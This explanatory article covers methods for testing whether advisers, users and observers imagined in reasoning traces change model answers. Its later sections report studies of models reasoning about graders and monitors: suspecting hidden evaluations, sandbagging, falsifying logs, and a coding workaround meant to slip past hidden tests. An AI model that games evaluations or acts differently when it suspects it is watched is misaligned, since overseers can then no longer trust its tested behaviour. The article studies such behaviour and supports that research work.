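# How to test whether imagined advisers, users and observers in a model's reasoning affect its answers

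## What imagined figures are and what it would mean for one to matter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving its answer. The trace often mentions people. For example, the model may write that an expert would disagree, that the person asking sounds upset, or that somebody is probably checking the result. An *imagined figure* is any adviser, user or observer that the model writes on behalf of, addresses or speculates about in its trace. The term implies nothing about whether a separate agent exists inside the model.

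Developers and safety researchers read traces to find out why a model acted as it did, so it matters in practice whether these figures affect its answers. If a trace contains the words "this may be a test" and the model then refuses a request, the suspicion may have caused the refusal, or the model might have refused anyway. A reader will easily conclude that the suspicion was the cause. Closer reading can't show whether that is right, so testing it requires an experiment that changes something and then looks at the answer.

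### From the question to the answer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a language model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) for the next token. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different text on different runs.

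Reasoning models generate text in the same way, with extra training. In the common recipe, which *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers let the model attempt problems and reward it only for giving a correct answer and for setting off its reasoning in the right format. The reward doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain. When the model answers, it takes the prompt and the whole reasoning trace as input, so any sentence in the trace *can* affect the answer. But the model could also compute the same answer from the prompt alone, without using that sentence.

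### Three figures and a dose of medicine

In an invented example, a user asks how much medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The user writes that the leaflet says 10 milligrams, but leaves out the words "per kilogram" that follow. The model might answer 10 milligrams, answer 200 milligrams, or decline and send the user to a doctor.

The line "a pharmacist would object that this is per kilogram" introduces an adviser into the reasoning trace. "The user is probably a worried parent" introduces a user surrogate, the model's stand-in for the person it is answering, and "this may be a test" introduces an observer. Only the pharmacist line contains a fact relevant to the arithmetic, though either of the others could plausibly make the model more cautious.

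Real traces contain comparable material. Kim and colleagues describe traces that read like debates between perspectives. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI collected traces in which models reason about graders and monitors. Such reasoning grew more common during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, the model had to hand a review board a copy of answers it had given in private, and it wrote in its trace that "there might be some 'hidden evaluation' that compares answers".

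Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue agent as playing a role, which suggests why a text predictor would write about people. The training text contains a great many characters, and the model continues a conversation in the manner of whichever characters fit it so far. They call the model with its sampling program a simulator and the characters simulacra. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to "think of an object" does not fix on one. It produces answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object. Similarly, if we rerun the pharmacist trace from a sentence earlier, the model may write about a nurse instead, or about nobody. Shanahan and colleagues take no stand on whether the network represents such characters internally.

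In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. They insist that the Assistant is a different kind of thing from the network that produces it, much as a character differs from an author. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this account explains, and they leave open whether a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or just as computation that helps produce the Assistant. So it is unclear whether the pharmacist is a character the Assistant imagines or just useful text.

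One of their experiments is relevant to user surrogates. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the *user's* voice, in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome leading to the harmful task 1% of the time. The pre-trained model it was built from gave the two outcomes nearly even odds in most variants. So when a model writes on behalf of a user, the text may reflect the Assistant's preferences. Applying this to reasoning traces is a guess, because the experiment tested a user's message.

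### Activations, probes and steering

The text is only the visible part of the process. At each token, every layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read and change them while the model runs.

A probe reads them. To build one, a researcher gathers activations from texts with and without some property, say "this is a test", fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and checks it on new texts. Steering changes them. The researcher finds a direction, a fixed list of numbers, and adds or subtracts it as the model generates. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, give the usual recipe for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference between the average activations at a given layer:

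v = mean activation(trait) − mean activation(no trait)

The projection of the current activation a onto this direction, ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖, measures how strongly the activation represents the trait. Replacing a with a + αv steers the model, with α setting the strength. In the dose case, one could build a "worried parent" direction by contrasting replies to worried parents with replies to nurses, then subtract it and see whether the advice changes.

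Neither tool proves as much as it may seem to. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied traces in which a model weighs several candidate answers, stopping at the token just before a wrong candidate was first named. They trained the same kind of probe to identify the candidate about to be named and, separately, the eventual answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. So a probe can score very well by detecting the next word. In Qwen3-8B, with different questions and a different probe, they found the opposite, with the final answer easier to detect than the upcoming candidate. The same caution applies to probes for imagined observers, since a "test" probe that fires just before the word "test" appears in the trace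 may have detected only that word.

A persona direction is not an agent either, and Herrmann and colleagues make the same point about theirs. They built eight, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier, and tracked them through traces from four models. The eight overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent directions. They helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but random directions helped about as much. Researchers choose the name for a direction, and they need further evidence to show that it fits.

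### What counts as an effect

The prompt sets up an internal state in the model, which produces the reasoning trace. The trace in turn affects the internal state as the model processes its own words. The final answer can depend on the trace, and also on the prompt in ways that bypass the trace's content.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, describe four ways a model's instruction, written reasoning and answer can be related. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, which determines the answer. With a common cause, the instruction drives both, and the reasoning explains the answer without affecting it. In full connection, both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer, and in isolation, neither does. The relationship can vary by task within one model. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's written steps with random ones, its accuracy fell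 from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication but stayed above 99% at addition. A misleading opinion in the instruction cut its addition score to 82.6% but did not lower its multiplication score. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the scheme, notes that a disconnect between the reasoning and the answer is hard to detect from the response alone unless the two contradict each other.

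The causal effect of a sentence is the difference between the distribution of answers when the sentence is in place and the distribution when a researcher removes or replaces it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher cuts the trace right after the pharmacist's objection and has the model finish it 100 times, and 80 of the answers are 200 milligrams. The researcher then cuts the trace just before the objection, has the model write a different sentence there and continue to an answer, and gets 200 milligrams in 50 of 100 runs. The objection raised the share of that answer by 30 percentage points.

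In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a measure. They generated 100 continuations with a sentence and 100 without it, discarding replacement sentences that meant much the same as the original. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], where p(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence and q(a) is its share with it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

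Co-occurrence between imagined figures and correct answers does not show that the figures affect the answers. Suppose traces that mention a pharmacist end in the right dose more often than traces that do not. The model may have detected the missing unit before writing anything, and that may have led to both the mention of the pharmacist and the right dose. Differences in difficulty can also distort the comparison. Kim and colleagues found most conversational behaviors more frequent on harder problems, so comparing traces with and without voices partly means comparing hard questions with easy ones.

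### Five possibilities

Fu and colleagues' scheme treats the reasoning as one block. Testing a single figure requires a finer division, because a sentence like the pharmacist's has a speaker and a message, and either could affect the answer. The table lists five possibilities and the result expected under each when a researcher edits the text.

| Possibility | Delete the whole sentence | Keep "this is per kilogram", delete the pharmacist |
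| --- | --- | --- |
| The figure is decoration | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| The advice matters, whoever gives it | Answers change | Answers stay the same |
| The figure itself matters | Answers change | Answers change |
| One internal state produces both figure and answer | Answers stay the same, and the sentence may come back | Answers stay the same |
| An internal representation acts although nothing is written | There is nothing to delete, yet answers differ from those of a model without the representation | There is nothing to delete |

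Mixtures are likely. The pharmacist's message might do most of the work and the professional title a little more.

By one measure, many steps in mathematical traces are decorative. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and again with the earlier steps altered too, to test whether it was sufficient. Each step's score is the average size of the two changes. On a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. The method needs numbers to alter, so it would not work on a step such as "the user is probably a worried parent".

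If deleting the pharmacist changes the answers, the pharmacist may not be the reason. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, shift the final answer more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An objection is a kind of backtracking, so "Wait, this is per kilogram" might have just as much effect without being attributed to a pharmacist.

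*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) directly supports the common-cause possibility. In models deciding whether to call an outside tool, a simple probe could decode the decision from activations, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. Steering activations along the probe's direction flipped the behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the behavior flipped, the trace often went on to justify the new choice. An imagined figure in such a trace could be part of that justification.

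Other decisions seem to form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a probe on a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene. For most of the trace, the probe did little better than a baseline that used only the text, but it improved sharply at the end. This is consistent with a decision that develops during the reasoning, though Han and colleagues saw a similar late jump when an answer was merely about to be written. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier exam questions, the answer was readable internally well before the trace stated it, while on harder science questions, it became readable at roughly the same pace as it emerged in the trace. A result about a figure in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about figures in another kind.

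Deletion can also fail because the deleted content returns. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often restate an idea after it is removed, so the researchers resampled until it stayed out and only then measured the effect. If the imagined pharmacist is deleted, the question of whether the dose is per kilogram may reappear two sentences later, and the answer will stay the same even though the idea was essential. Handwritten edits can also fail because they do not fit the surrounding reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a simple insertion test, in which researchers place a hint in the trace and compare 100 generations per question with and without it. In the decision scenarios in *Thought Branches*, sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the outcome little, while sentences with the same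 intended meaning that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more. A null result from inserting a handwritten pharmacist may therefore only mean that the model ignored a sentence it had not produced.

The last row of the table is the hardest to test from text. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a note that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and picked out 40 traces that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then put increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt without the note. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, which suggests that the note had influenced the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The researchers knew to look for the professor's influence because they had put the note in the prompt, but the prompt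 contains no such record of a figure the model supplies itself, such as a suspected grader. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, reasoning about graders in one OpenAI scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behavior also fell. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing it down.

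## Finding and counting imagined figures in reasoning traces

Researchers have to find an imagined figure before they can delete it. A text search would catch the pharmacist in "a pharmacist would object that this is per kilogram", but other figures are harder to identify. Kim and colleagues counted voices, which a trace need not name, by having a second language model decide where one perspective stops and another starts. OpenAI counted reasoning about graders and monitors, which o3 sometimes called "they" and sometimes gave odd names of its own. Both counts are real findings about how models write, but neither is a count of the imagined figures in a trace.

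### Voices that a judging model assigns

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to six models, which produced 49,572 traces. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models. The other four are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow instructions but without the later training in long reasoning. They produced traces because the prompt told them to reason step by step before answering. The main comparisons pair each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

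A judging model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four conversational behaviors in every trace. The researchers then estimated how much more often a reasoning model showed each behavior than its relative did, using the equation

Y = α + β(model) + γ · log(length) + μ(problem) + error

Here Y is 1 if the trace shows the behavior more than once and 0 otherwise. The term μ gives each problem its own baseline, so the estimates compare models on the same problem. The γ term controls for the number of words in the trace. The table gives the difference in β between the two models in each pair, in percentage points.

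| Behavior | What the judge looked for | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | "What if...? Then..." | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea, assumption or approach | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | 1.2 (not significant) | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if..." | 19.1 | 34.4 |

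Most of these differences are large. The exception is conflict in the DeepSeek pair, the behavior closest to what people mean by a debate. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.19 conflicts per trace and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.50, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote far more, with about 30 pieces of information per trace against about 8, by the judge's count. In the regression, the gap in conflict shrinks to almost nothing. The yes-or-no measure may hide part of a real gap, since a trace with two conflicts counts the same as a trace with ten. Kim and colleagues report the other three behaviors in their main text and this one in a supplementary table. At equal length, then, conflict is more common in QwQ-32B's traces than in its relative's, but it may not be more common in DeepSeek-R1's than in DeepSeek-V3's.

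One weakness of the adjustment for length is that it uses the same curve to relate length to behavior for all six models. If hardly any of DeepSeek-V3's traces are as long as DeepSeek-R1's, the adjustment relies on extrapolation to compare them.

The measured rate at which models argue with themselves also depends on the mix of problems. Traces on one set of graduate-level science questions averaged 6.57 conflicts, while traces on Boolean expressions averaged 0.50. Difficulty explains only part of this difference, because a logical-deduction task that the judge rated at the bottom for difficulty still averaged 3.12.

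The judge also counted twelve social roles from Interaction Process Analysis, Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for observing small groups. The roles fall into four categories: asking, giving, positive reactions and negative reactions. In traces of equal length, DeepSeek-R1 was 18.9 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask repeatedly, 16.2 points more likely to react negatively and 27.8 points more likely to react positively. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 20.0, 45.0 and 31.2 points, in the same order. Kim and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign of exchange between parties, whereas the instruction-tuned models mostly produce monologues.

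The breakdown by role gives reason to doubt that reading. Two of the twelve roles, solidarity and antagonism, include raising or lowering another person's status, and both averaged 0.00 per trace, after rounding, in both reasoning models. The negative category consists almost entirely of disagreement and "tension", which includes expressing uncertainty, and the positive category is mostly agreement. A person thinking alone who muttered "not sure", "no, that's wrong" and "right" would score on all three.

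The researchers checked the judge by comparing its scores with those of a human rater and another language model, GPT-5.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average across behaviors and role categories was 0.756 with the human and 0.875 with GPT-5.2. Agreement with the human was lowest for question and answer, at 0.634, and nearly the highest for conflict, at 0.864. These figures are decent, but they show only that different readers can apply the same instructions similarly, which can happen even when the definition they share is poor.

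The definition matters most for the number of voices, which the judge worked out from separate instructions. Kim and colleagues defined a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role". The signs they listed include words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", a change from calculating to checking, a correction, and a move to another subproblem. The judge was told to treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

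By these rules, a person working alone could easily count as several people. Here is an invented trace for the dose question: "The leaflet says 10 milligrams. But wait, is that per kilogram? Let me check. Yes, so 20 times 10 is 200." The trace doesn't mention a pharmacist or anyone else, but it contains three of the listed words and phrases, along with a check and a switch to calculation.

In one published example, the judge found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, including a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions, a builder of molecular structures and a "critical verifier". The planner's first passage opens with "First, I need to figure out", the expert's with "I recall that" and the builder's with "I think", so three of the five voices use the same "I". Several passages the judge assigned to the verifier are single sentences that begin with "But".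 In another example, the judge found seven voices in a trace about rewriting one sentence.

The pronoun "we" can mislead in a similar way. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and report that, partway through, two personas appeared that recognized themselves as a group by writing "we". They quote the line "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", but mathematicians who work alone often write like that too.

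These voices were therefore assigned by a judge. The judge was not instructed to record whether the trace names, quotes or addresses anybody, so the counts do not show how often a model brings in an adviser like the pharmacist. A trace full of "wait" and "actually" could have a high voice count without mentioning any adviser, and a smooth paragraph that mentions what a pharmacist would say might be counted as only one voice.

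### What the test on human debates shows

The judge did well on text with known speakers. Kim and colleagues took 1,196 transcripts of Intelligence Squared debates, each with two to eight participants, removed the speaker labels and merged each transcript into a single block of text. The judge's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers and 0.89 with the true number of turns.

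In a harder test, the judge had to identify who spoke each word. The judge numbers its speakers arbitrarily, so the researchers matched its numbers to the real debaters in whichever way gave the most agreement. With this matching, the judge attributed 82% of words correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average is 73% when weighted by how often the judge had found each number of voices in models' traces. With two equally talkative speakers, random guessing would get about half the words right, and the matching step can raise that score but not lower it. The judge clearly beat chance, but its 82% is less impressive given that baseline.

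The judge's success on debates does not show that a trace has speakers. Every transcript in the test had at least two people in it, so the test could not show whether the judge splits one person into several. The judge can return a single voice, as it did for DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same chemistry problem, but that was an easy case because the trace reached a wrong answer without any self-correction. The test also needs text by one author who keeps changing their mind, such as transcribed recordings of students solving problems aloud. If the judge found three voices in a typical student, finding three in DeepSeek-R1's trace would be little evidence of separate speakers.

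A debate transcript also records who spoke each word. One model writes all of a trace, so no record exists against which a judge's segmentation could be right or wrong. The 73% estimates how well the judge would do on debates with as many speakers as it finds voices in traces, not the share of a trace's words that it gives to the right speaker.

Debates also differ from traces in style, because each debater has their own background, opinions and turns of phrase, whereas a trace comes from a single model. Under the instructions for dividing up the text, the judge has to treat a moderator's interjections and one-minute warnings as separate segments, a rule that is of little use outside debates.

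The personality scores had no comparable test. The judge answered a ten-item questionnaire as if it were each voice, rating statements such as "tends to find fault with others" and "gets nervous easily". Kim and colleagues then measured how much the scores varied within a trace. The voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces varied more than those in DeepSeek-V3's on four of the five traits, above all on neuroticism, and less on conscientiousness. This result is partly circular, because if the judge marks off a passage for correcting an error and then rates it for fault-finding, the passage will score as disagreeable. The critical verifier scored that way, although the fault it found was in the structure of a molecule. The debates did provide a check on the judge's descriptions of expertise, whose variety correlated at 0.55 with the variety in the debaters' real biographies.

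Kim and colleagues also looked for support in activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components called features. A language model had written a short description of each feature, and another model sorted the 32,768 descriptions, marking 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise. Using the same sorting method, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of both kinds of feature than the traces of instruction-tuned models did.

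These categories are very broad. Nearly half of all features fall under expertise, including one for "numeric values and their mathematical operations". The descriptions are also unreliable. The supplementary tables list feature 26139 twice with identical activation figures, once as phrases about social interaction and community engagement and once as mathematical concepts about integers. Feature 14476 also has two descriptions, emotional themes in narratives and quantities with their units. The traces were about arithmetic puzzles, so the mathematical descriptions are much more likely to be right. A wide range of active features may therefore reflect variety in the mathematics as much as variety in the characters.

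The researchers are more careful in the text than in the title. They write that their goal "is not to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such discourse. Elsewhere, however, they say that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies". The counts support a weaker claim, that reasoning models write in a more conversational style than related models even at equal length. The experiments with steering features and training on dialogue provide evidence about whether that style improves answers, but they don't establish how many speakers there are.

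### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

An observer is in one way easier to detect than a voice, because the model has to mention it in the trace. The difficulty is deciding which statements to group together. The simplest case is verbalized evaluation awareness, where the model writes that the situation may be a test or monitored. A narrower category is awareness of an *alignment* evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. For example, the released version of o3 sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment".

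OpenAI also uses a broader category, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the prompt sets up. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes players choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model that avoids a command because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, even if it hasn't decided whether it is in a test and wherever it thinks the request came from. Mistaken reasoning also counts, since a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. In the dose case, "this may be a test" is evaluation awareness, and "whoever scores this probably wants a referral to a doctor" is metagaming.

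The researchers followed o3 through part of the training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples that expressed awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment scenarios. On capabilities evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. The researchers also used a model to judge the traces for metagaming, which rose on both kinds of evaluation. More recent training runs showed a similar increase.

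The low starting figures suggest that false alarms were rare, at least at first. If the grader often mistook ordinary text for suspicion of an alignment test, it would have found some in the engineering tasks. It flagged only 2% of the early alignment samples, so at most 2% were false alarms. A steady false-alarm rate therefore can't explain the rise to 20.6%, though a growing one could if o3's later traces were stranger and harder to classify.

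Longer reasoning could also explain the rise in metagaming, as it could for the voices. In the Log Falsification scenario, a model records values above a permitted limit and has a motive to falsify the log. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly constant. This evidence is simpler than a regression because it requires no assumption about how length affects the count. But it covers only one scenario, and length may matter more in others.

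Another result suggests that o3 became more inclined to mention tests but no better at recognizing them. When the researchers asked the model afterwards to tell real transcripts from evaluation transcripts, its performance did not improve significantly over the same period. More frequent statements about tests are therefore weak evidence that a model knows more about them.

The incentive in the prompt also affects how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In Sandbagging QA, the model answers science questions after learning that it is being evaluated and that a score *above* a threshold will block its deployment. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly.) OpenAI also ran a reversed version, in which a score *below* the same threshold blocks deployment. Both versions announce the evaluation, but reasoning about it increased significantly over the course of training only in the first,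 under a wide range of definitions of evaluation awareness. This is probably because only the first version penalizes a good score, which gives the model something to deliberate about.

A prevalence rate describes a model together with a set of prompts, because the same model, given the same questions and the same announcement, reasons about the evaluation more or less often depending on what it stands to lose. For much of their analysis, the researchers used five scenarios chosen for technical reasons, and they state that there is no principled reason to average over those five in particular.

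Metagaming rates after safety training vary just as much by scenario, so an average of the three scenarios below would not represent any of them. In Log Falsification, metagaming almost disappeared between the late stage of this training and o3's release. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, it fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In Sandbagging QA, it more than doubled, from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

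In ordinary use, the rates are far lower. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of turns. The researchers also warn that the rates are not comparable between models. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in real use.

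People confirmed each of these cases by hand, and there is little alternative when events are this rare. A hypothetical automatic filter that wrongly flags 1% of conversations would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, along with perhaps one real case. Reading the flagged conversations removes the false alarms but can't recover cases the filter missed, so the deployment figures are best read as minimums for the sampled traffic.

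### Watchers, scoreboards and Redwood

Searching o3's reasoning only for the obvious terms "test", "grader", "monitor" and "evaluation" would have missed many references to observers. OpenAI found that the model also wrote about "watchers", a "scoreboard" and an "aggregator". These words were rare early in training but later became more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the scenario.

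A word list that omits "watchers" therefore undercounts the later traces, where the word often means an overseer, while a list that includes it throughout miscounts the early traces, where it more often refers to something in the story. Anyone comparing two stages of training has to check what each word means at each stage. The researchers found unusual words by comparing how often words appeared in the traces with how often they appear in ordinary web text, but they still had to read extensively by hand to see which of these words referred to oversight. Some odd words, such as "illusions" and "overshadows", also appeared in reasoning that had degenerated into near-nonsense.

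Counting names can also mislead. Across the five scenarios, o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than it mentioned its own developer. Redwood Research is a small, real-world organization that studies AI safety, but the name seems to stand for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's own tests to Redwood. Counting every mention as a belief about who was watching would therefore probably overestimate how often o3 thought Redwood was watching.

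### How much a transcript can show

Critics of the metagaming category object that it relies on reading too much into the transcripts, partly because of how it is defined. To say that reasoning lies outside the story of a scenario, one has to know where the story ends, and the person who wrote the prompt may be the only one who does. The model receives text and has to work out what kind of request it is. If the prompt announces an evaluation, as in Sandbagging QA, then wondering how the evaluation works looks like ordinary attention to the task. In one of the transcripts that OpenAI published, the model is asked whether the question is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", which nobody could answer without thinking about oversight.

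The definition excludes some of these cases, namely scenarios in which the prompt supplies all the available information about feedback and oversight. In other transcripts, the model goes well beyond the request. In the impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements. It makes sense to call that an observer that the model itself supplied.

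The other part of the objection is that a reader can make a coherent story from a few sentences of a long, tangled trace, but a different selection would often make a different story. In one Log Falsification trace, the model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In another scenario, it uses reward, grade and score more or less interchangeably. OpenAI's researchers concede much of this. In some scenarios, they found it difficult to say whether the model, by the end of the training they studied, thought it was in an alignment evaluation. They also write that the reason for its misaligned actions "is not directly interpretable from reading the chain of thought", and that metagaming does no harm in itself.

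The objection is strong against conclusions from single transcripts but weaker against the trend, because a definition that is too broad was presumably also too broad at the start of training, when the narrower category stood at 2%. The trend measures only what the model wrote, so claims about what it believed need further evidence.

### A checklist for counting

A count that other people can rely on needs roughly the following.

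1. Decide what the unit is before reading any traces. Keep separate tallies for people the trace names or quotes, people it speculates about and voices that a judge assigns. Give users their own tally. "The user is probably a worried parent" has no clear place in either set of categories above, although a user surrogate may affect an answer as much as a grader does.

2. Note what the prompt already contains. A pharmacist whom the user mentioned is not an adviser that the model imagined, and a model that discusses a test announced in the prompt has not invented an observer.

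3. Run the judge on text where the right answer is one voice or no observer. For voices, use a single person thinking aloud and correcting mistakes. For observers, use traces that discuss tests as a subject, such as reasoning about medical tests or software tests, since these contain the tempting words.

4. Have people read some of the traces that the judge did not flag, as well as those it did, without knowing which model or stage of training each came from. This gives the judge's hit rate h and its false-alarm rate f. The true share is then about (observed share − f) / (h − f). With invented figures of h = 90% and f = 5%, an observed share of 20% points to a true share of about 18%, but an observed share of 6% points to only about 1%. The rarer the figure, the more the false alarms matter.

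5. Compare models on the same problems, and report the count per trace and per thousand words. If the difference appears in only one of the two, length is probably responsible for much of it.

6. Rebuild the vocabulary for every model and every stage of training, and check a sample of each word's uses in context.

7. Report each scenario separately, and include a version with the incentive reversed wherever the scenario gives the model something to gain or lose.

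8. Publish complete traces, including some that the judge found hard to classify and some in which it found nothing. A short excerpt that contains the word "watchers" will nearly always look convincing.

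## Inserting and removing an imagined observer in the trace

To test whether an imagined observer changes a model's behavior, an experiment has to add or remove the observer, most directly by editing the trace. Counting how often a model writes "this may be a test" does not measure that effect. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company's report on the model offers almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. For a score of 6, a judging model must connect signs of awareness inside the model to a concrete choice, but it infers that connection from reading, without testing it.

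### How to run the test

In the dose question, the outcome of interest could be whether the model recommends that the parent see a doctor. The researcher first needs questions that the model answers differently on different runs. If the model already recommends a doctor in all 100 runs, no inserted sentence can raise that share. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, used only math problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

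To test insertion, the researcher takes traces that never mention a test, cuts each one at a chosen point, adds "This may be a test" and lets the model continue to a new answer. Removal follows the pharmacist example, with the cut just before the sentence about a test. In both cases the researcher must delete the later text, because the model wrote it after the original sentences and it may already contain the original answer.

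Making the model answer immediately after the edit takes less compute than letting it finish reasoning, but it can give a different result. Calculations appeared to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer, whereas plans and expressions of doubt stood out when the model finished its reasoning. A plan affects the answer only once the model has carried it out. A suspicion about being tested might work the same way, by making the model reread the request before it decides.

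Each edit needs many continuations because the answers vary by chance. With n continuations in each condition and answers split about evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between conditions is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For 100 continuations each, that is 14 percentage points, so researchers can detect only a large effect from one edited trace. They therefore pool many traces. With 2,600 continuations in each condition, the margin falls below 3 points, although it will be wider if the edit's effect varies between questions.

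Finally, the test needs a control condition, because interrupting a trace may change the answer whatever the inserted sentence says. In an invented example, the model recommends a doctor in 45 of 100 continuations with no insertion, in 60 after "This may be a test", and in 55 after "Let me consider how I'm approaching this" in the same place. The observer then accounts for 5 percentage points and the interruption for 10. For removal, the matching control is to cut the trace just after the sentence about the test and let the model continue from there, so that both conditions involve a cut and fresh reasoning but only the control keeps the observer.

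### Eight models and four benchmarks

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran both tests on eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. In one, answers were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 4. In another, the model faced choices in which misaligned behavior would help it reach its goal. The third contained moral dilemmas. The fourth contained political statements, and the model's views on them were classified as left-leaning, right-leaning or noncommittal.

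They also compared unedited traces. They ran each question ten times, separated the runs that mentioned a test from those that didn't, and took the majority answer in each group.

| Design | With the observer | Without the observer | Reported effect, all models pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural traces | Runs that mention a test | Runs on the same question that don't | At most 3.7 points; ω up to 0.31, mainly on safety |
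| Insertion a third of the way through | A sentence about being evaluated | A sentence about the model's own thinking, unrelated to evaluation | ω of 0.06 or less on every benchmark |
| Insertion at the start | The same | The same | 11.3 points toward noncommittal political answers; ω = 0.27 |
| Removal | New continuation from just after the sentence | New continuations from just before it, until one never mentions a test | ω of 0.12 or less |

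The symbol ω stands for Cohen's omega, which measures how far one set of proportions lies from another:

ω = √ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of answer i in the comparison condition and pᵢ is its share in the other. If the answers shift from 50/50 to 55/45, each of the two terms is 0.05² / 0.5 = 0.005. Their sum is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.1 as a small effect, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

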